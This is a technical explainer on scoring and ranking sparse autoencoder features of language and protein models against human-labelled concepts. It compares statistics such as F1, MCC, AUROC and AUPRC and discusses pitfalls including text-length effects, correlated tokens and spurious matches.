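# Ranking sparse autoencoder features against human-labelled concepts

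## What is being searched, and for what

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers train SAEs on language models, which process text, and on protein language models, which process the amino-acid sequences of proteins. They often use SAEs to look for the feature that responds to a concept people have labelled in a set of examples, such as sycophancy in chat replies or a binding site in a protein. They usually score every feature by how well it matches the labels, then rank the features by score. A feature can rank first because it responds to the concept, because it responds to something that tends to accompany the concept, or by luck.

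### How an SAE works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds an activity vector $\mathbf{x}$ for every token, which is a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity vectors, with only a few features present at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives this hypothesis as the core motivation for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

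Training an SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. The encoder turns the activity vector into one non-negative number per feature, the feature's activation:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $b_i$ belong to feature $i$, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximate copy of the activity vector by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each in proportion to its activation:

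$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Sparsity comes from the training objective. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, minimised the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

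The first term measures the error in the copy. The second penalises activation with weight $\lambda$, which favours explaining each token with few features. The three dictionaries trained this way held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them fired on any one token. Many dictionaries are smaller. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Meta's Llama-3-8B, which is 32 features for every dimension of the activity vector.

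Other designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a threshold. Under TopK, a feature may be zero only because $k$ others were stronger on that token, so its activations depend on the rest of the dictionary. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trains with TopK at $k = 64$ and then switches to a JumpReLU threshold so that each feature can be computed on its own.

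The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and makes no reference to concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that doing well on this objective is separate from recovering a particular structure. Because training uses no labels, it produces only a numbered list of features. Feature 5,030, for example, is at first just a direction and a record of where it fires.

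### Naming a feature and finding a feature

Researchers attach meaning to the list from either end. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, call the two approaches bottom-up and top-down.

In bottom-up work, researchers start from a feature and try to find out what it responds to. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard method, which is to show a language model ten phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not, and ask for a label that captures the difference. The label is a guess that researchers can test on further examples. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions for 1,200 protein features. Claude then predicted how strongly each feature would fire on a separate set of proteins, using the description and the Swiss-Prot database's information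 about those proteins but no activations. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

In top-down work, researchers start from a given concept and look for the feature that goes with it. This report is about that search. Looking up "sycophancy" in a list of ready-made feature names depends on the descriptions being good, and Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, warns that off-the-shelf descriptions are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training data. Scoring the activations themselves avoids that dependence.

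The search covers only the concepts that someone thought to label. The database concepts that Simon and Zou used accounted for fewer than 20% of the features in any layer. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the cause may be the choice of layer or site, the constraints built into the dictionary, its training data or the encoder. When a search succeeds, the top feature has been picked from tens of thousands of candidates, so its score is partly due to the number of candidates. Naming has this problem to a lesser degree.

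### The table behind the search

Most methods for matching features to concepts share one structure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, went through 19 of them and reduced each to a list of activations over a set of examples, a list of concept labels over the same examples, and a score that compares the two lists. Setting the lists for all features side by side gives a table. With invented numbers, a search for sycophancy looks like this:

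| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | … | Feature 65,536 | Label: sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 4.1 | 0 | … | 0.3 | 1 |
| Reply B | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | … | 0 | 1 |
| Reply C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | … | 0 | 0 |
| Reply D | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | … | 0.2 | 0 |

The researcher computes a ranking statistic for each feature column against the label column and sorts the features by it. Feature 2 would rank high here. A real table usually has far more features than texts. Carlson designed his method for economists working with open-ended survey answers, and it handles about 10,000 features and often only a few hundred texts.

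Some studies have labels for many concepts. The procedure in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) scores each feature against every concept on training data, assigns it its best-scoring concept, and then scores that pairing again on test data. The second scoring is necessary because the training data was already used to choose the pairing.

### Who supplies the labels

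Labels may come from an existing annotated dataset, from human raters, or from a model used in place of raters. The text may also be generated from an instruction, which then serves as the label. With several raters, the label can be the fraction who saw the concept in the example.

An easier alternative is to label each text by its source. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined the common practice of labelling every text from a collection of worked-out reasoning as positive and every text from a collection without it as negative. The labels then reflect which collection a text came from as much as whether it contains the concept, so they also reflect any difference in vocabulary, layout or length between the two collections.

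Expert labels have gaps too. Simon and Zou took theirs from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, with 433 concepts over 50,000 proteins. One of their features fires on a single position in a short pattern called the Nudix box. One protein on which it fired strongly had no Nudix label, but a different database, InterPro, showed that the pattern was there. The scoring had counted a correct response as an error, and such missing labels lower the scores of good features.

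### One row per token or one row per text

A protein study can use one row per amino acid because a binding site is at a particular position in the protein. For sycophancy, which is a property of a whole reply, one row per reply is more natural.

Scores can be misleading when a feature and a label cover spans of different lengths. Another of Simon and Zou's features fires on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a protein region hundreds of amino acids long. In the test set it never fired outside such a region, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled positions, so it looked like a poor detector. Simon and Zou therefore counted false alarms per amino acid but hits per region, and on that count the feature found every region.

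The choice of row also changes how high shuffled data scores. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026), features fired on roughly 1% of the positions in a protein, and shuffled data scored around 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the row was a whole protein, shuffled data typically scored about 0.5, on a somewhat different measure with the same scale. A score of 0.4 would therefore be well above the shuffled baseline for positions but below the one for whole proteins.

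### Pooling, and how text length gets in

A row for a whole text needs one number per feature, although the SAE supplies one per token. Researchers have several ways of pooling them:

- The maximum keeps the strongest activation anywhere in the text. It suits a concept that may show itself in one phrase, and it is sensitive to a single stray token.
- The mean treats all tokens equally. It suits a quality that runs through the text, such as tone, and it dilutes a signal that appears once.
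- The last token relies on the fact that, in a model that reads from left to right, the final position has access to everything before it. A feature need not fire there, however. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a text.

No single way of combining activations across tokens has worked best in every comparison. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which pooled raw activation vectors to detect environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best on the environmental task and the maximum worked best on the other two. For document retrieval with SAE features, *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that summing activations beat taking the maximum by a small, consistent margin, probably because a sum preserves the evidence from repeated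 firing. Many searches over whole texts use the maximum, including those by Ma and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues. For some analyses, Jiang and colleagues then convert the maximum to a yes-or-no value.

Ma and colleagues chose the maximum partly to reduce sensitivity to text length. Compared with a sum, which grows in proportion to length, it does. But some sensitivity remains, since a longer text gives every feature more opportunities to fire. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the concept and fires on any token with probability $q$, independently of the others. The probability that it fires at least once in a text of $L$ tokens is

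$$1-(1-q)^L$$

If a feature fires on each token independently with probability $q = 0.001$, the chance that it fires at least once is about 10% in a text of 100 tokens and 63% in a text of 1,000. If the sycophantic replies in a dataset are longer than the others, thousands of unrelated features will therefore seem to detect sycophancy. Recording only whether each feature fired does not fix this. Taking the mean activation over tokens does, but one strong activation then counts for a tenth as much in a text ten times as long, and the averages for short texts are more erratic.

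Some features may also track text length itself. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to find them. Within each domain of human-written text, it compares the longest tenth with the shortest tenth and takes the ten features that differ most, then keeps those that are among the ten in every domain. A simpler precaution is to match the lengths of positive and negative examples before computing anything.

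### Silent features and unequal scales

Some features never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. A dead feature gives a column of zeros, which cannot match any labels. Its correlation with a label is undefined, because the formula divides by the column's standard deviation, which is zero. It is sensible to drop such columns.

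In a table of a few hundred texts, many live features will be silent as well, or will fire only once or twice. Researchers can drop these too, provided they select them by how often they fire, without using the labels. When the concept is rare, however, too high a threshold can remove useful features. If only five texts contain the concept, a minimum of ten firings would remove a perfect detector.

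Features also differ in the size of their activations. Part of this difference is arbitrary, because halving a feature's activations and doubling the length of its direction leaves the decoder's output unchanged. Templeton and colleagues remove this arbitrary part by multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's direction. Simon and Zou instead divide each feature by the largest activation it reached on 50,000 proteins, so that all features run from 0 to 1 and a threshold such as 0.5 has a comparable meaning for each. One extreme protein can then squeeze all the other values towards 0. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for picking small sets of features for a task, caps high values and divides by a percentile of the feature's activations, so single outliers matter less.

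Rescaling activations affects only some statistics. The difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples favours features with large activations. Statistics that use only the order of the activations, or that divide by their spread, are unaffected.

### Tokens from one text are not independent examples

Using one row per token overstates how much independent data a table contains. Fifty replies of 200 tokens each give 10,000 rows, but the tokens in a reply share an author, a topic and a style, and often a single label copied to every row. The model's activations are also correlated across nearby tokens. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the signal along a feature's direction persisted over the tokens after the feature fired, and it faded more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

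Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If $n$ rows come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two rows of the same group, the rows are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the fifty replies, a correlation of only 0.05 brings 10,000 rows down to about 913. With a correlation of 1 there would be 50, one per reply.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the effective sample size of grouped rows depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff. The relevant correlation is how strongly rows from the same group tend to fall on the same side of it. About 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent observations for a cutoff at the median and 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. A table of SAE activations therefore has no single effective sample size. The reduction depends on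 how often a feature fires and how long its bursts last.

Examples in a dataset can overlap heavily. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set of 17,942 rows drawn from nine distinct sentences, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that counting several model outputs for one prompt as separate cases would have inflated one sample more than a hundredfold. Protein sequences can also be closely related, so Setlur and colleagues grouped the Swiss-Prot sequences by similarity and took at most one from each group to keep large families from dominating.

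The text, or the family of related texts, should therefore be the unit for computing uncertainty and for holding out data. If some tokens of a reply help to choose a feature and the rest of that reply serves as held-out data, the check partly repeats the selection. The problem is somewhat smaller when labels vary within a text. For example, comparing binding sites with other positions in the same protein is informative, but only about that protein.

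### Two kinds of spurious feature

A spurious feature is one that the search selects although it does not respond to the concept. There are two kinds, with different causes.

A chance match is a feature with no real association with the concept that ranks high because the search tried many features on few examples. If six of twelve replies are sycophantic, and each feature fires on each reply independently with probability one half, a given feature has one chance in 4,096 of firing on exactly the six sycophantic replies. A dictionary of 65,536 such features would contain about 16 perfect matches, all due to chance. Real features fire less often and overlap with one another, so the numbers would differ, but searching many features on few examples can still produce chance matches.

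A 2009 neuroscience study placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of the many components of the network's activity correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the usual significance threshold, although the network had learned nothing. These components were not SAE features, but comparing many SAE features with a concept can produce chance correlations in the same way. A correction for the number of comparisons should remove such weak correlations.

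A correlate match is a feature that responds to something that accompanies the concept in the data. Ma and colleagues give the example of text in which a model reasons step by step, which tends to use words like "Wait", "But" and "Let" more than direct answers do. A feature that fires on "Wait" will separate the two sets of texts well, but it would also fire on a note asking someone to wait outside. A significance test will correctly confirm that the feature is associated with the labels, but it would be a mistake to call it a reasoning feature.

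More data of the same kind removes chance matches but not correlate matches. Increasing the number of replies from 12 to 24, half of them sycophantic, cuts the expected number of perfect coin-toss matches from 16 to about 0.004. The "Wait" feature keeps its rank however many reasoning texts the researcher adds, as long as they contain the word. To lower its rank, the researcher needs different examples, such as reasoning without the word and ordinary text with it.

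It can be impossible to tell which kind a match is from a small sample. If most of the sycophantic replies among the twelve are about cooking, a cooking feature will rank high. If cooking is no more common among sycophantic replies in general, the match was due to chance, and a test on fresh replies will show this. But if the replies all come from a recipe forum where flattery is the custom, the feature will rank high on fresh replies from that forum too.

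## Scoring features against yes-or-no labels

About a dozen ranking statistics are commonly used with yes-or-no labels, and they can rank different features first on the same data. A feature can err by missing texts that contain the concept or by firing on texts that don't. The statistics weight these two errors differently, and several also depend on how rare the concept is.

In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the feature's activation on example $i$. Of the $n$ examples, $n_1$ are positives, which contain the concept, and $n_0$ are negatives, which do not. The share of positives is $p = n_1/n$.

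### Comparing average activations

The simplest statistic is the mean difference, the average activation on positives minus the average on negatives:

$$\text{mean difference} = \bar a_1 - \bar a_0$$

The weakness of mean difference is that it depends on the feature's scale. A feature that activates at 1 on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, and is zero otherwise, scores 0.8. A feature that activates at 100 on 5% of positives, and is zero everywhere else, scores 5. Sorting by mean difference ranks the second feature higher, even though it misses 95% of the positives.

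Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, a method for finding features in an image generator, uses a variant taken from an earlier method called SAeUron. It compares the feature's share of all activation on the concept with its share on other concepts:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{concept})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{concept})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{others})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{others})}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ over a set of images, and the sums run over the whole dictionary. Dividing by these sums corrects for a difference in total activation between the two sets of images, but it does not put features on a common scale, because the divisors are the same for every feature.

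Cohen's $d$ does. It divides the mean difference by the typical spread of the activations within each group:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n-2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations among positives and among negatives.

Pearson correlation divides by the spread of all the activations together. When the label $y_i$ is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, the usual formula simplifies:

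$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}} = \frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_0}{s_a}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

with $s_a$ the standard deviation over all examples. Apart from a tiny correction for sample size, the two statistics are linked by

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}}}$$

For a single concept, $p$ is fixed, so $r$ rises whenever $d$ does and both give the same ranking. Across concepts of different rarity, they can rank differently. The relation between $r$ and $d$ also requires the pooled spread defined above. Some software instead uses a plain average of $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$, which gives the positives far more weight when they are few and can change the ranking.

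### Counting hits and false alarms

Other statistics use only whether the feature fires. Each example is then a true positive (TP) if the feature fires and the concept is present, a false positive (FP) if the feature fires but the concept is absent, a false negative (FN) if the feature does not fire but the concept is present, or a true negative (TN) if the feature does not fire and the concept is absent.

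$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on positive examples, and recall is the share of positive examples on which it fires. Either is easy to maximise alone. A feature that fires only once, on a positive example, has perfect precision, and one that fires on every example has perfect recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of examples where the feature fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

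$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

As Oikarinen and colleagues prove, $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the choice between these two never changes a ranking.

A more general version of F1 lets the researcher decide how much recall counts:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

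Values of $\beta$ below 1 favour precision. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches features of image models to attributes that people have marked in pictures. It recommends $\beta = 0.5$ because it combines several features per attribute, so no single feature needs high recall.

F1 and IoU ignore true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

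$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{n_1\,n_0\,m\,(n-m)}}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples on which the feature fires. MCC equals the Pearson correlation between the label and a column that is 1 where the feature fires and 0 where it does not. It runs from −1 to 1 and is about zero for a feature unrelated to the concept. F1 has no such fixed zero. A feature that fires on every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.18 when 10% of texts are positive, and 0.67 when half are. Such features are common when a researcher takes the maximum activation over long texts.

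MCC has another meaning in SAE research. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses it for mean correlation coefficient, which measures how closely an SAE's directions line up with the true directions in artificial data. This measure doesn't take into account labels or whether features fire.

### Comparing the order of activations

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) needs neither a scale nor a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half:

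$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pos}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{neg}} \left(\mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]\right)$$

A feature unrelated to the concept has an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC is named after one way of computing it, as the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of negatives on which the feature fires as the threshold is lowered. *VFUSE* (2026), a study of virulence in protein models, scores each of 12,288 features by the AUROC of its mean activation.

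Ties matter more for SAE features than for most classifiers because a feature is exactly zero on most examples. A positive example on which the feature does not fire can at best tie with a negative one. So a feature that fires on a share $t$ of the positives has an AUROC of at most $0.5 + t/2$, even if it never fires on a negative. Ma and colleagues kept only features with an AUROC of at least 0.6, which excludes any feature that fires on fewer than 20% of positives.

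That filter came from a check on the choice of statistic. Ma and colleagues first ranked features by Cohen's $d$, then repeated the search on Google's Gemma-3-4B with AUROC. The 100 features selected in the second search had an average AUROC of 0.667 and an average $d$ of 0.830, comparable to the original selection. They take this as strong agreement between the two statistics, but the evidence is weaker than that because two different sets of features can have the same average, and the AUROC selection also required a minimum $d$ of 0.3.

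The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also comes from lowering the threshold step by step, but it averages the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall at the $k$-th threshold. An unrelated feature scores about $p$, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is poor if 30% of texts are positive and impressive if 1% are.

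All of these statistics give higher scores to features that are more active when the concept is present. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of activations with the Jensen–Shannon distance. This measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average, so it can detect a difference in shape even when the means are equal. But the distance has no sign, so a feature that fires only when the concept is absent scores as high as one that fires only when it is present.

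### Three features on 1,000 texts

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts contain the concept, and that three features have the following records:

- Feature A fires on 90 positives and 90 negatives.
- Feature B fires on 40 positives and no negatives.
- Feature C fires on 5 positives and no negatives.

To keep the arithmetic simple, each feature has an activation of 1 whenever it fires.

| Statistic | A | B | C | Ranked first |
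|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | A |
| Cohen's $d$ | 2.66 | 2.58 | 0.72 | A |
| Pearson correlation, MCC | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.21 | A |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B and C |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | A |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.10 | A |
| $F_{0.5}$ | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.21 | B |
| IoU | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.05 | A |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | B |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | A |
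| AUPRC | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | A and B |

Precision does not distinguish B from C, although B fires on eight times as many positives and C's five correct firings could be luck. Accuracy, the share of all texts on which firing and label agree, is an even worse measure because it ranks C above A and would give a feature that never fires the same score as A, 0.90.

F1 and MCC put A and B close together, while AUROC puts A far ahead. For features that are simply on or off, AUROC reduces to

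$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{TP}{n_1} - \frac{FP}{n_0}\right)$$

so one extra hit makes up for $n_0/n_1$ false alarms. In this table that is nine. A has 50 more hits than B, which would outweigh up to 450 false alarms, and it has only 90. The mean difference is the expression in brackets, so for on-off features of equal strength it gives the same ranking as AUROC.

Whether A or B is better depends on the purpose. Someone screening chat replies for human review might prefer A, since a reviewer can discard the false alarms. But there is more reason to call B "the sycophancy feature", because half of A's firings are on something else.

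### Why the rarity of the concept matters

A and B have similar scores only when about 10% of texts contain the concept. The next table changes only the share of positives and keeps each feature's behaviour the same, so A still fires on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives.

| Statistic | Feature | 50% positive | 10% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| | B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
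| MCC | A | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| | B | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| AUPRC | A | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| | B | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When 1% of texts contain the concept, only one in twelve of feature A's firings is correct. Feature B scores higher than A on MCC when the concept is in fewer than 9.4% of texts, and on F1 when it is in fewer than 7.4%. Their AUROC scores stay the same because recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on how common the concept is. At 1%, one hit therefore offsets 99 false alarms in AUROC.

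Researchers often build datasets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, even for concepts that are rare in ordinary text. On such a dataset A beats B on every statistic in the table, and the winner may be mostly wrong when it fires in normal use. Collecting a new dataset is not always necessary. If $\pi$ is the share of ordinary texts that contain the concept, the precision to expect there is

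$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Feature A has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so its precision falls from 0.90 on the balanced dataset to under 0.01 when the concept appears in one text in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the negatives in the dataset resemble ordinary texts. For very rare concepts, a few hundred negatives are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough.

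### Where to set the firing threshold

Precision, recall, F1, IoU and MCC all need a rule for when a feature counts as firing. The simplest rule counts any activation above zero. This rule needs no tuning and treats all features alike. Klotz and colleagues use it, as does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data where the true features are known. Klotz and colleagues deliberately discard the size of the activation because they want a feature that responds weakly to one concept and strongly to another to score badly, since it has not separated the two.

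The zero rule can also give a good feature too low a score. Suppose that 80 of A's 90 hits are strong but only 10 of its 90 false alarms are. Counting only strong activations gives 80 hits and 10 false alarms, which raises F1 from 0.64 to 0.84 and MCC from 0.62 to 0.83. AUROC and AUPRC use the order of activations, so they reflect this difference without a threshold. AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.94, and AUPRC from 0.46 to 0.77.

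A fixed threshold above zero suits some features better than others. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed percentage of the highest activations as firing, and choose the percentage on a small set of held-out neurons. F1 did worse than correlation in their comparison, and they suspect this is partly because no single percentage suits all neurons. Researchers can instead try several thresholds for each feature and keep the best score. Each threshold is another attempt at matching the labels, so they have to fix the chosen threshold before scoring the feature on held-out data.

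### F1 against protein annotations

Simon and Zou trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. They scored each rescaled feature against each of the 433 Swiss-Prot concepts at five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and kept the best F1. That makes about 22 million scores per layer.

They used half of the 50,000 proteins to choose features and the other half to test them. For each concept, they took the feature with the highest F1 on the first half and reported its F1 on the second. They also counted the features whose F1 with some concept exceeded 0.5 on both halves. The best layer had 2,548 such features, while at most 46 of the model's own neurons passed the same test in any layer. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons covered 15.

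The scores also separate features that respond to the same protein structure at different levels of detail. Three features with similar directions fire on a barrel-shaped fold, called a beta barrel, in one family of transport proteins. One fires almost exclusively there and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two also fire on beta barrels in other proteins, so their precision is lower and their F1 scores are 0.793 and 0.611.

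Simon and Zou count recall per region, so the feature that fires on two positions of a long domain has an F1 of 1 instead of about 0.02. This also makes high recall easy to reach for long regions. A feature that fires at random on 1% of positions has a 95% chance of hitting a region of 300 amino acids at least once. When recall is 1, F1 exceeds 0.5 whenever precision exceeds one third. A feature can therefore be among the 2,548 even if nearly two thirds of its firings are outside the labelled regions.

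### MCC over several thresholds

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding where a language model represents broad concepts such as animals, countries or vehicles. Its data are sentences that stop just before a word for the concept, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". Each row of the table holds the feature activations at a sentence's last token, where the model is about to predict the next word ("Egypt" in this example). The negatives are activations unrelated to the concept.

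For each feature, they set nine thresholds at different quantiles of its activations, compute the MCC at each one and keep the highest. They then steer the model with up to 16 of the top features, since several features may share a broad concept. The dictionaries for the two Gemma models they tested have about 65,000 features each, so searching either model for one concept produces nearly 600,000 MCC values.

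Quantiles adapt to each feature's scale, so no rescaling is necessary. They work less well for features that rarely fire. If a feature is zero on 98% of the examples, every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th is zero. Nine evenly spaced quantiles over all examples would give that feature only one distinct threshold, while a feature that fires often would get up to nine thresholds, and so more chances at a high score. Taking the quantiles over only the non-zero activations removes this imbalance.

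Keeping the highest MCC also leaves out features that fire when the concept is absent, since their MCC is negative. Ranking by absolute value would include them. That can help if the goal is detection, but few people would call such a feature the feature for the concept.

### Testing the statistics themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which statistics are reliable enough to judge an explanation of a neuron. Their framework, NeuronEval, covers 18 statistics and variants. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the first three.

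The possible explanations are "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal". Every picture on which the neuron fires shows an animal, so its precision is 1 for both "animal" and "pet". It also fires on every dog, so its recall is 1 for both "dog" and "pet". IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.33 for "cat", 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", so the correct explanation, "pet", scores highest.

They swap the usual meanings of precision and recall because they treat the neuron's firing as the truth and the concept as the prediction. They therefore use "recall" for the share of firings on which the concept is present, which most authors, including Simon and Zou, call precision. For the same reason, they call the usual AUROC "Inverse AUC" and the usual AUPRC "Inverse AUPRC". The swap does not change F1, IoU or correlation.

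Two tests generalise the pets example. Both start from a neuron and the concept that describes it best.

- The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad.

In both cases the score should drop. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each statistic to run from 0 to 1, then measured the share of neurons whose score dropped by more than 0.001. They ran the tests in eight settings with vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A statistic passes if the share exceeds 90% in every test.

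The table gives their averages over the eight settings under the usual names. The last column comes from another experiment, described below.

| Statistic | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
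| AUPRC with roles reversed | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | MAD | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |

Correlation, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the means), F1, IoU and the reversed AUPRC all pass. The recommended AUPRC is therefore the reversed one, not the one normally used to rank features. The usual AUPRC is borderline. It passes on real neurons, but only 89.5% of the simulated cases pass the extra-labels test, and the failures occur when exactly half of the examples are positive.

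AUROC and mean difference fail the missing-labels test because of rare concepts. If a feature fires on one text in 1,000 and matches its concept perfectly, it scores 1 on F1, MCC and AUROC. Removing half of the concept's positive labels turns half of the feature's firings into false positives. F1 then falls to 0.67 and MCC to 0.71, but AUROC falls only to 0.99975, because the new false positives are a tiny share of the negatives. SAE features are often this sparse, so the weakness matters more for them than for ordinary neurons.

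A good statistic can still fail if the choice of examples is biased. Some studies save effort by scoring a neuron on its strongest activations plus a random sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this, with 25 examples of each kind, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test, because its score dropped for only 60% of neurons. The sample left out most of the examples where the concept was present but the neuron was inactive.

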